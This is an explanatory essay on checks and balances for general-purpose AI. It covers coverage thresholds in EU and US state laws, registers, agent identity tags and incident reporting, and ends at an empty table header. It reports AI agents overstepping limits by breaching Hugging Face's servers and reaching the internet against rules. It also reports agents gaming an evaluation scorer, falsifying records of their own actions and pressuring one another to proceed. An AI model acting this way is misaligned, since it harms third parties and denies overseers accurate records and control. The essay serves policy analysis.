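# Checks and balances for AI whose activities cannot be listed in advance

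## Why AI activity is hard to bound, and what counts as a check

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Companies increasingly run such models as AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Most safety law names an activity, such as selling a drug or flying an aircraft, and attaches duties to it. That method works badly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a model or every action an agent will take. In response, lawmakers, developers and researchers have proposed or introduced registers, incident reports, audits, human supervisors, stop orders and liability rules. Some proposals also assign personal blame to a human being.

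### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on its own research systems with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were not allowed to use the internet, and the company had left off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

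Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records on OpenAI's premises. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

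In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using such a board and breaking the rules by reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down a shared internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board, their staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparatory steps through other companies' systems. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's own servers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they then gained administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

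Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous AI attacker and said the company did not know whose model it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led its security staff to the test runs only on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker had been its own models.

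Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that finding the test's solutions, the motive given in that first announcement, was a lesser concern. Many ExploitGym tasks have no solution by the permitted route, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for a general way to fool the scorer. The attack grew out of that search. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the investigators found only small tests of the technique. OpenAI later established that its scorer did not contain the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their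 scores.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and read around 1,300 transcripts, but they worked within limits that OpenAI helped set. They had six days on site. OpenAI fixed the dates under review and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover the adequacy of its safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of its own response. It could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they flag. They could not query the main model. No human team could have read all the text in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages, which are based on logs and sampling, are therefore more reliable than the account of motive.

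### Four reasons why scope is hard to bound

Medical devices show how the law can regulate a product whose uses are known in advance. The maker of a blood glucose meter declares what the meter is for, tests it for that purpose and submits the evidence to be judged against the declaration. Doctors sometimes use devices in other ways, but the declared use lets everyone tell when they do, and a maker that wants to market the device for a new purpose generally has to produce new evidence. This arrangement fails for general-purpose models for several reasons, four of which were present in the July incident.

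One model can have many uses. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product and, with its safeguards reduced, was also involved in a break-in. A model's behavior can depend heavily on its setting. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model ran with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions. A finding that a model is safe therefore means little without a specified setting. The purpose of a request can also be hard to determine. When Hugging Face's staff submitted the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

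A developer also learns what a model can do only after training it, whereas an engineer designs a glucose meter to do one thing and then tests whether it does it. OpenAI runs evaluations like ExploitGym to find out what its models can do, and uses the results to decide which safeguards a product needs. The developer therefore has to run the test before it knows how dangerous the test is. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their board. Testing the agents one at a time would not have settled what they could do as a group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, however long it ran. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised teamwork began as a spillover from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

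An agent also chooses its own intermediate steps. ExploitGym assigned each agent one target program to attack through one specified weakness. The agents inferred on their own that Hugging Face might hold something useful. They also took up goals from one another. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's system because the task did not cover it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part. A list of permitted tasks would have allowed all of these runs, because each agent's assigned task was permitted.

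Finally, harm can occur before there is any product. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model behind most of the attack, so a legal duty that begins when a company puts a product on the market would not have applied to it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's frontier AI statute did not require OpenAI to report the incident, partly because the statute excludes this kind of safety evaluation. People still tend to think of AI models as products. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are pressing the company for answers. It describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model in July, although OpenAI says it never released the model that did most of the damage.

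People had foreseen this kind of incident, even though nobody could have listed the route it took. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, whose office sued OpenAI in November, called the attack a "predictable result" of the company's culture, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson objected to the company being singled out, answering that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, but did not claim that the attack was a surprise. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the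 breach. That estimate deserves some caution because the company improved its monitor with hindsight. Rules for general-purpose AI cannot list every action in advance, but they can require somebody to watch for kinds of harm and give somebody the power to act.

### Four powers and their holders

A check is one body's power to see, question, correct or stop what a separate body does. A developer that reads its own logs is exercising control over its systems. Good control may prevent more harm than any regulator, but it is a check only when whoever reads the logs does not answer to the people whose work the logs record.

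Seeing what AI agents do requires access. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own machines but could not trace it to a laboratory. OpenAI held the transcripts, but its monitors did not run on these evaluations. This power belongs most naturally with somebody who has continuing access to the developer's records. Those records must be stored where the agents cannot alter them, because some of the agents were experimenting with false entries.

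Investigators need independence, including the freedom to choose their questions. Wijk and colleagues had excellent access for six days but could not ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The Decoder reports that before their report appeared, METR had argued that independent investigators should also look for root causes in training and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The seven questions agreed with OpenAI covered neither topic. A body that depends on the developer's invitation cannot easily insist on a broader investigation. A public authority is better placed to do so. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But a prosecutor's office seldom has staff who can read a thousand agent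 transcripts.

Correcting a problem requires authority over the remedy. Only the developer has the engineers and access to retrain a model or rebuild a test environment, so it will nearly always make the repair itself. But it should not be the only judge of whether the repair is sufficient, because it bears the cost of the delay. A regulator or court can order a correction and demand proof of it without knowing how to write the code.

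Stopping an AI depends mostly on speed, because an attack that spreads across several clusters in 13 hours will be over before a court can act. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A duty officer can hold the power to pause, provided that the officer's pay and standing do not depend on the run continuing. Someone outside the company should decide whether a halt lasts for months, because that decision has larger stakes and can be made more slowly.

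The case for separate holders thus rests on conflicting requirements. A checker with continuing access tends to become dependent on the developer, while an independent one is less familiar with the developer's systems. The person who can act within half an hour is also rarely the right one to conduct a three-month inquiry. But separation makes it easier for information to get lost, as happened within OpenAI. One team saw the warning signs in May, but what it knew did not reach the leaders who could have kept the tests switched off in July. Dividing these powers among several organisations means that information has to be passed on more often. A system of checks therefore needs firm duties to share information, or it will repeat the same failure on a larger scale.

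### Who can be made to answer

The law attaches duties to persons, and it matters a good deal which person and which kind of duty.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The body that trains a model | OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Operator | The body that puts a model to work | A bank runs a model as its customer assistant |
| User | The person who gives the system a task | A customer asks the bank's assistant to cancel a card |
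| Natural person | A human being | The engineer who starts a test run |
| Legal person | Any entity that can hold rights and duties in law, including a company | OpenAI Group PBC, which can sign contracts and face lawsuits |
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for an act or omission; criminal law usually requires a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness | A manager knows that agents are attacking a stranger's servers and lets them continue |
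| Liability | A legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm, with or without blame | A delivery firm pays for a crash that its driver caused, though the firm hired and trained the driver with care |

The case is unusually simple because in July OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and its own staff set the task. If a bank had run the model on a customer's instruction, the developer, the bank and the customer could each have blamed the other two. California has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, both of which are legal persons. The complaint also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims, according to IBTimes UK.

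A company can owe compensation for harm that nobody in it intended. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* still predicted questions about liability. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had intentionally done the same thing, it would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. OpenAI says no human directed the attack. If that is right, any culpability would be for something earlier, such as recklessness in running the tests or in passing over the signs from May, though nobody has established that anyone was culpable.

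### The chain from coverage to revision

These powers and duties depend on one another in a rough order, so a failure in an early one disables much of what follows. First, a rule has to cover the right developers and activities, including tests before release. Covered developers then have to register their systems and report incidents, because outsiders cannot question what they do not know about. Since developers have an interest in what they report, someone independent has to verify it. Audits are periodic but agents run continuously, so people have to supervise the agents between audits, as far as they can follow what the agents are doing. Correcting any fault found along the way requires a body that can order a change, a withdrawal or a halt.

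Some harm will get through, and liability then puts the cost on a company, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand. But a company can treat that cost as a business expense. Some therefore argue for blaming individuals as well, since a person who may lose their career or liberty has a different reason to refuse a dangerous run. Each of these measures gives some people power over others, so authority has to be divided, and overseers must themselves be subject to checks. The measures also need revision, because a definition of coverage based on this year's models may miss the ones that matter next year.

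## Deciding which developers and systems the rules cover

Legislators have five main ways to decide which general-purpose AI developers and systems a safety law covers. They can list uses, measure the computation used in training, test what a model can do, look at the developer's size or spending, or name harmful actions. Most frontier AI laws combine two or three of these.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, contains a useful standard for comparing ways of deciding who is covered. It directs a state department to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or releasing a model, and that outsiders can verify (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI legislation). A definition also has to pick out the developers or systems that could do serious harm. Training compute and revenue come closest to meeting California's three tests, but they are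 only rough guides to danger. More direct measures tend to become available late and are hard for outsiders to check.

### Listed uses

The EU's AI Act began as something close to product-safety law. Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the 2021 proposal focused on particular uses and their risks, and that legislators added requirements for generative AI only in the last stages, after ChatGPT appeared. The older approach remains in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the European Commission (2025) treats separately from the obligations for general-purpose models.

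Article 3 of the Act bases a system's "intended purpose" on the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider therefore largely determines the intended purpose by declaring what the system is for, and anyone with these documents can check the declaration.

A list of regulated uses works well for software built to rank job applicants. It does much less to constrain the maker of a general assistant who never mentions recruitment, even if managers use the assistant to rank applicants. The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but that only helps when the provider can foresee the misuse. A list can also cover a simple scoring tool because of where somebody uses it, while missing a far more capable model that has no declared purpose.

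### Training compute

Under the EU Act and the newer American statutes, coverage depends on the model itself. The EU Act has two tiers. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many downstream products. Article 51 puts some of these models in a higher tier for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As amended to July 2026, the text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities for that tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

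California uses a fixed definition, whereas the EU uses a presumption. In California, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, match California's almost word for word. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, use the same 10^26 threshold.

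| Law | Models covered | Developers covered | Notable additions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 | Any provider that places a model on the EU market | The Commission can designate other models, and providers can contest the presumption |
| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 | Anyone who trains one, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the line |
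| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited colleges there |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits become compulsory a year later |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates for Illinois. New York's enforcement also begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

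Developers can estimate the compute for a training run with a standard approximation:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text or other data that it processes. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

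Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 1.2 × 10^26. Training one with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24. A run slightly shorter than the first falls between the European and American thresholds.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Above the EU's 10^25 | Above the states' 10^26 |
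|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |

Compute is attractive as a boundary mainly because the developer chooses both numbers before it starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Outsiders have a harder time because developers often keep the figures to themselves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) had to rely on third-party estimates when they placed the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below California's threshold in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

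Compute thresholds also cover some models that they shouldn't, such as a mediocre model trained on poor data with 10^26 operations. In the EU, a provider may contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025). The three states' definitions include no way to do this.

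### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

A count of training operations is most informative when developers improve their models mainly by making one long training run larger, but they now have several other ways to improve them.

One is further training after the main run, when developers use fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve particular skills. A modest amount of well-chosen training can greatly change what a model does. The state laws count the operations used in this training, so the middle run in the table would cross the 10^26 line if its developer added a little more than 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning.

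But the state laws appear to leave a gap when a different company does the extra training. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose a small firm downloads a 1.2 × 10^26 open-weight model and spends 10^24 operations making it better at breaking into servers. On the most natural reading, the firm is not a frontier developer because it did not do most of the training. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would not have covered the firm either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered fine-tuned versions of the largest models only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

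Distillation creates a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the 50-billion-parameter model in the table were distilled from the trillion-parameter one, it would still count as 9 × 10^24 under the formula, even though much of its ability came from a training run more than ten times larger.

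New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes. The replacement text has no such clause. The EU's guidelines partly cover smaller variants, which still count as general-purpose models if the larger models they came from did. That keeps them in the EU AI Act's lower tier but does not by itself put them in the tier for systemic risk.

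Developers and users can also use more computation when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work alongside other copies. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A thousand copies of the 50-billion-parameter model, each writing ten million tokens about one problem, would use 10^21 operations, about one nine-thousandth of the number used to train it. Neither the EU nor the states would count any of these operations. A count of training operations also would not have shown what the OpenAI agents could do as a group in July.

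According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), models below the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software built around them. A compute threshold will therefore increasingly miss dangerous models, though it is still a simple way to find most of the largest ones. Legislators can lower the threshold, but it will then cover more harmless models too.

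### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do would be more direct. The EU Act allows this by placing a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An accompanying recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that thresholds could take account of how many people a model may affect.

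The developer usually has to run the tests because it has the model and the computers. It also has a reason to test less thoroughly, since a high score brings more duties. Even an honest test measures the model in one setting, and OpenAI's measurements after the July attack showed how much the setting can matter. A test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. It can also wrongly bring a model under the rules, for instance when the model saw the answers in training or does well on exam questions but cannot carry out a dangerous task.

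Capability is also harder to use as a threshold because developers cannot estimate it in advance, as they can with compute. The EU's definition also shifts as the best models improve. A model that could already help someone attack a power grid may no longer match the most advanced ones, even though it is no safer than before. A fixed standard, such as the ability to complete a specified kind of intrusion without help, would avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on the specification and keep the test secret.

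The three states do not use capability to define who is covered. They require each large developer to set its own capability thresholds and describe them in a published safety framework. Capability then affects which precautions the developer takes.

### The developer's size or spending

A developer's size is much easier to establish, because accountants can measure its revenue and a regulator can check their work. All three states set the threshold at gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. They include the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the rules by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

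Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report when they release a frontier model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those above it must write a safety framework and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state.

Revenue is an unreliable measure of danger, however. A laboratory with billions in investment but no products yet would count as small, while a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would count as large. California's legislature acknowledges this weakness in the statute's findings, which state that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require more legislation.

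Spending on training is a better measure. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training met thresholds for both computation (10^26 operations) and cost (above $100 million). The developer estimated the cost from cloud prices when training began. The RAISE Act originally combined the same two figures, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Other bills before the Illinois General Assembly used cost alone or covered models that met either threshold.

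The choice between "and" and "or" matters because computing gets cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million. An equally capable model that would have met both thresholds a year or two earlier then meets only the compute threshold, so a law that uses "or" still covers it but a law that uses "and" does not.

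### The action taken

A legislator can also regulate conduct, regardless of which model or company is involved. Ordinary criminal law does this by making it an offence to break into someone's server, whatever tool the intruder uses. This approach suits agents well because nobody has to foresee the steps an agent will take. Investigators use logs and other evidence to establish what happened, usually after the event.

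The state laws borrow this idea in their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This drafting is sensible because it specifies kinds of conduct and leaves the method open.

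The definition then sets a very high threshold for harm. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that could do $900 million of damage to a hospital network would not meet this threshold. Neither would a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, because the law does not add incidents together.

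Boundaries of this kind miss activity that nobody detects or can trace. They can also cover innocent activity, as when a security company's agents attack a client's network with permission and look exactly like criminal intruders. Their main defect is that they seldom prevent harm directly. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement begins only after harm has occurred.

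### Regulating companies or regulating uses

Because every measure of a model has serious gaps, there is a good argument for regulating the developer as an entity. A regulator could supervise a company because it does a great deal of frontier AI work, and the company's duties would then cover all of that work, including training, testing, security and how staff pass on warnings. The July incident supports this view. One important failure was that word of the message board did not reach the leaders who could have stopped the tests, and an evaluation of the models would not have found that. A company also changes more slowly than its models, so the regulator would not have to decide whether the rules covered each new version.

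SB 53 is only partly a form of entity regulation. A developer becomes subject to the law by training a frontier model, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. If the developer distils a smaller model that falls below the frontier threshold, the framework does not have to cover it, though a fuller version of entity regulation would.

An entity rule still needs a trigger, and the available ones (revenue, spending and compute) have the faults already described. Errors matter less, however, when the trigger only has to identify a handful of companies, most of which exceed any plausible threshold by a wide margin. The objection that small developers would escape is harder to answer. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for crime will never look like a frontier laboratory, so entity rules need to be supported by rules on actions.

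Others would regulate only the uses of AI. A model that is harmless when it drafts a menu may be dangerous when it sets a drug dose, and the hospital knows far more about the second use than the developer. Medical and financial regulators already understand these settings, and rules on use don't restrict research. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues on political grounds that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining American laboratories and should concentrate on how people deploy AI.

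Hadfield replies that governments regulate electricity directly as well as the appliances that run on it. A hospital cannot inspect how an AI developer trained its model, and every business that builds on the model inherits any fault. The comparison is imperfect because engineers know which voltages are safe, but nobody has an equivalent standard for a general-purpose model. Because Hadfield recognises this, she does not claim that danger begins at her proposed threshold, only that the government cannot see what developers are building beyond it.

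A compute threshold seems best suited to triggering only a duty to describe a model to the government, because covering a few harmless models then adds little burden. A threshold that triggers expensive duties needs to match the danger more closely, and compute alone no longer does. Rules on use would still be necessary for hospitals and banks, but they are not enough, because the agents in July caused harm before any customer had a use for the main model.

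### Models that stay inside the company

The EU Act has a large gap for models that only the developer's own staff use. A "provider" of a general-purpose model is someone who places it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. On its face, internal use does not meet that description. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 narrows the gap. When a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

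The American laws apply earlier: in all three states, a person becomes a frontier developer when they begin training a frontier model, even if no outsider ever uses it. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its precautions before using a model extensively in-house. It sends summaries of internal risk to the state, normally every three months.

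A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation, so the public may not learn about an internal model. A developer below the revenue threshold does not need a framework or the quarterly summaries, and if it never releases its model, it has to report only critical safety incidents.

Coverage also depends on location. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company could avoid it by training and using an internal model entirely in Texas. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers will operate their advanced models in those states and across the country. That is persuasive for products, but less so for internal models. Rules on actions are harder to avoid by moving,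 because a victim in New York can complain about a break-in wherever the model was running.

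## Registration, identification and incident reports

Once a law covers a developer, officials still have to find out what the developer is building and what has gone wrong. They can use a register to learn which models and agents exist and who is responsible for them, and incident reports to learn about failures. Both depend on what the developer knows about its own systems, so neither helps much with problems the developer has not noticed.

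### A confidential register of models

In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, joined the jurist Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in proposing a national register of frontier models. Governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices, and courts rely on registered names and addresses when someone files a lawsuit. When they wrote, China had registers for algorithms and chatbots, but the United States had nothing similar for AI.

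Under the proposal, a developer that wants to deploy one of its most advanced models in the country files a disclosure with a government registry. The disclosure states how much compute and data went into training, where the data came from and how many parameters the model has. It describes the tests the developer has run and what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The model does not have to pass any test, but the developer faces penalties for lying or leaving things out. The original threshold sat just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and Hadfield expected it to move. She argues that the burden should be light, since a well-run company ought to know these things about its product already.

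Only the government would see the disclosures. Hadfield compares this with tax, where officials see commercial details that competitors do not. She wants the government to understand the technology before it decides what to regulate, and she leaves it to other laws to make developers publish information. Confidentiality probably also makes developers more candid, since they can admit a dangerous capability without revealing it to rivals or criminals. But outside researchers, who might spot an omission, would never see the disclosures. The registry would therefore need expert staff to compare them and notice when one company has failed to test for something that another has found.

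Under Hadfield's proposal, buyers would do much of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new recruit may work in the country, as do banks that fail to check that a business customer has registered. Companies that buy AI models, or services built on them, would likewise face penalties if they failed to check that the developer had registered. Unregistered developers, including foreign ones that domestic inspectors could not visit, would then lose their customers.

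The buyers' duty would also let the government halt most commercial use of a model without needing access to the developer's computers. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet looked for, the registry could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and every commercial customer would have to stop using them. For this to work quickly, a customer's software might have to check the model's status each time it sends a request.

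This off-switch has no effect on a model that has no buyers, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is also weak against copies, because a business that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without contacting anybody. Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check the register. She notes that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the proposed threshold, but this becomes less true as developers release larger ones.

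### Identifying agents

A supplier who has sold goods to an AI agent and wants to be paid needs to know who sent the agent, and a register of models does not provide that information. Hadfield illustrates the problem with a test that Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, devised for advanced agents, in which the agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that passed could sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices along the way. The agents available in mid-2025 needed the user to enter a name and card number for each purchase, so sellers could usually tell whom they were dealing with, but sellers lose that information when agents act alone for days.

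Hadfield wants each agent to have a public, durable and traceable identity. The identifier would have to lead to a human being or business that the law holds responsible, and to an address where court papers can be served. Company registers already work like this, since a creditor can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders. Legislators would still have to decide whether the user or the developer should be responsible, and the register could then record that party's name.

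Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society to give AI agents digital "dog tags", standardised data that state an agent's owner, identity, permissions, capabilities and authority. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent, for example, wants to know who owns the agent and whether the owner has authorised it to spend that much.

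As with models, the people who deal with an agent would have to check its registration. If the government revoked that registration, the agent would quickly lose its economic value. Private identification schemes can serve some of the same purposes for their own members, but Hadfield doubts that they can do so for outsiders, and a stranger harmed by an agent has usually not joined the scheme.

Agents are much harder to identify than cars because they can be copied. One model can run as thousands of agents for thousands of customers, so the model's name does not identify who is responsible for a particular act. Each running agent, and every helper it creates, needs its own link to an operator. Anyone can also copy a plain-text tag, so the operator would have to sign it cryptographically so that the other side could check the signature against the register.

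Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove any tag that the developer built in, and the developer often doesn't know who they are. The duty to register therefore has to fall on the operator. Honest operators would comply, and dishonest ones would have trouble opening accounts or renting servers if banks and cloud companies required a valid identifier. This check doesn't work on intruders, because they don't ask to do business with their target. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, gave it no opportunity to demand a tag.

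### Agents that nobody answers for

The Berkman Klein researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have a "canine" framework for cases in which identification fails. They take it from medieval English animal law, which treated dogs according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner, and they sort AI systems by the same two criteria.

| | Somebody answers for the system | Nobody clearly answers for it |
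|---|---|---|
| Lower danger | Pomeranian: New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips | Fox: an open-source language model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher danger | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

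The researchers compare AI systems to four animals, based on how dangerous the systems are and whether they have owners. The owner of a less dangerous system, a "Pomeranian", fixes its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. The owner of a dangerous system, a "pit bull", does the same under closer regulation. The law mostly tolerates less dangerous systems without owners, or "foxes", though a developer could still be liable for knowingly sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Dangerous systems without owners are "wolves". The researchers do not necessarily recommend exterminating them, as medieval England did with real wolves, but they want regulation to keep them away from anything they could damage.

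In the framework, a tag can move a system from the right-hand column to the left, which gives a victim somebody to sue, but it does not make the system less dangerous. One general-purpose model can fall into several of these categories, so each use of a model has to be sorted separately.

The second factor, "domestication", raises a further difficulty. According to Harvard Magazine, it refers to how responsive a model is to the person or company using it, but the categories depend on whether anybody is accountable, and somebody can be accountable for a model that has stopped responding to its user. The magazine describes the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents, though out of control, had an owner throughout. A reliable tag might have let Hugging Face call OpenAI at once. The tag would have had to come from OpenAI's network, because agents that falsify records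 of their own actions might also remove a tag.

When an AI system has no owner, Weinstock suggests that the law might treat it somewhat like a corporation, and that industry-funded insurance pools or a government fund could compensate its victims. Hospitals, banks and power companies would then be mainly responsible for prevention, and would have to refuse access to any agent without a valid tag.

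### What triggers an incident report

Registration describes a system before anything has gone wrong, and incident reports come afterwards. Reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how long the company has to send it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline after the company learns of the incident |
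|---|---|---|---|
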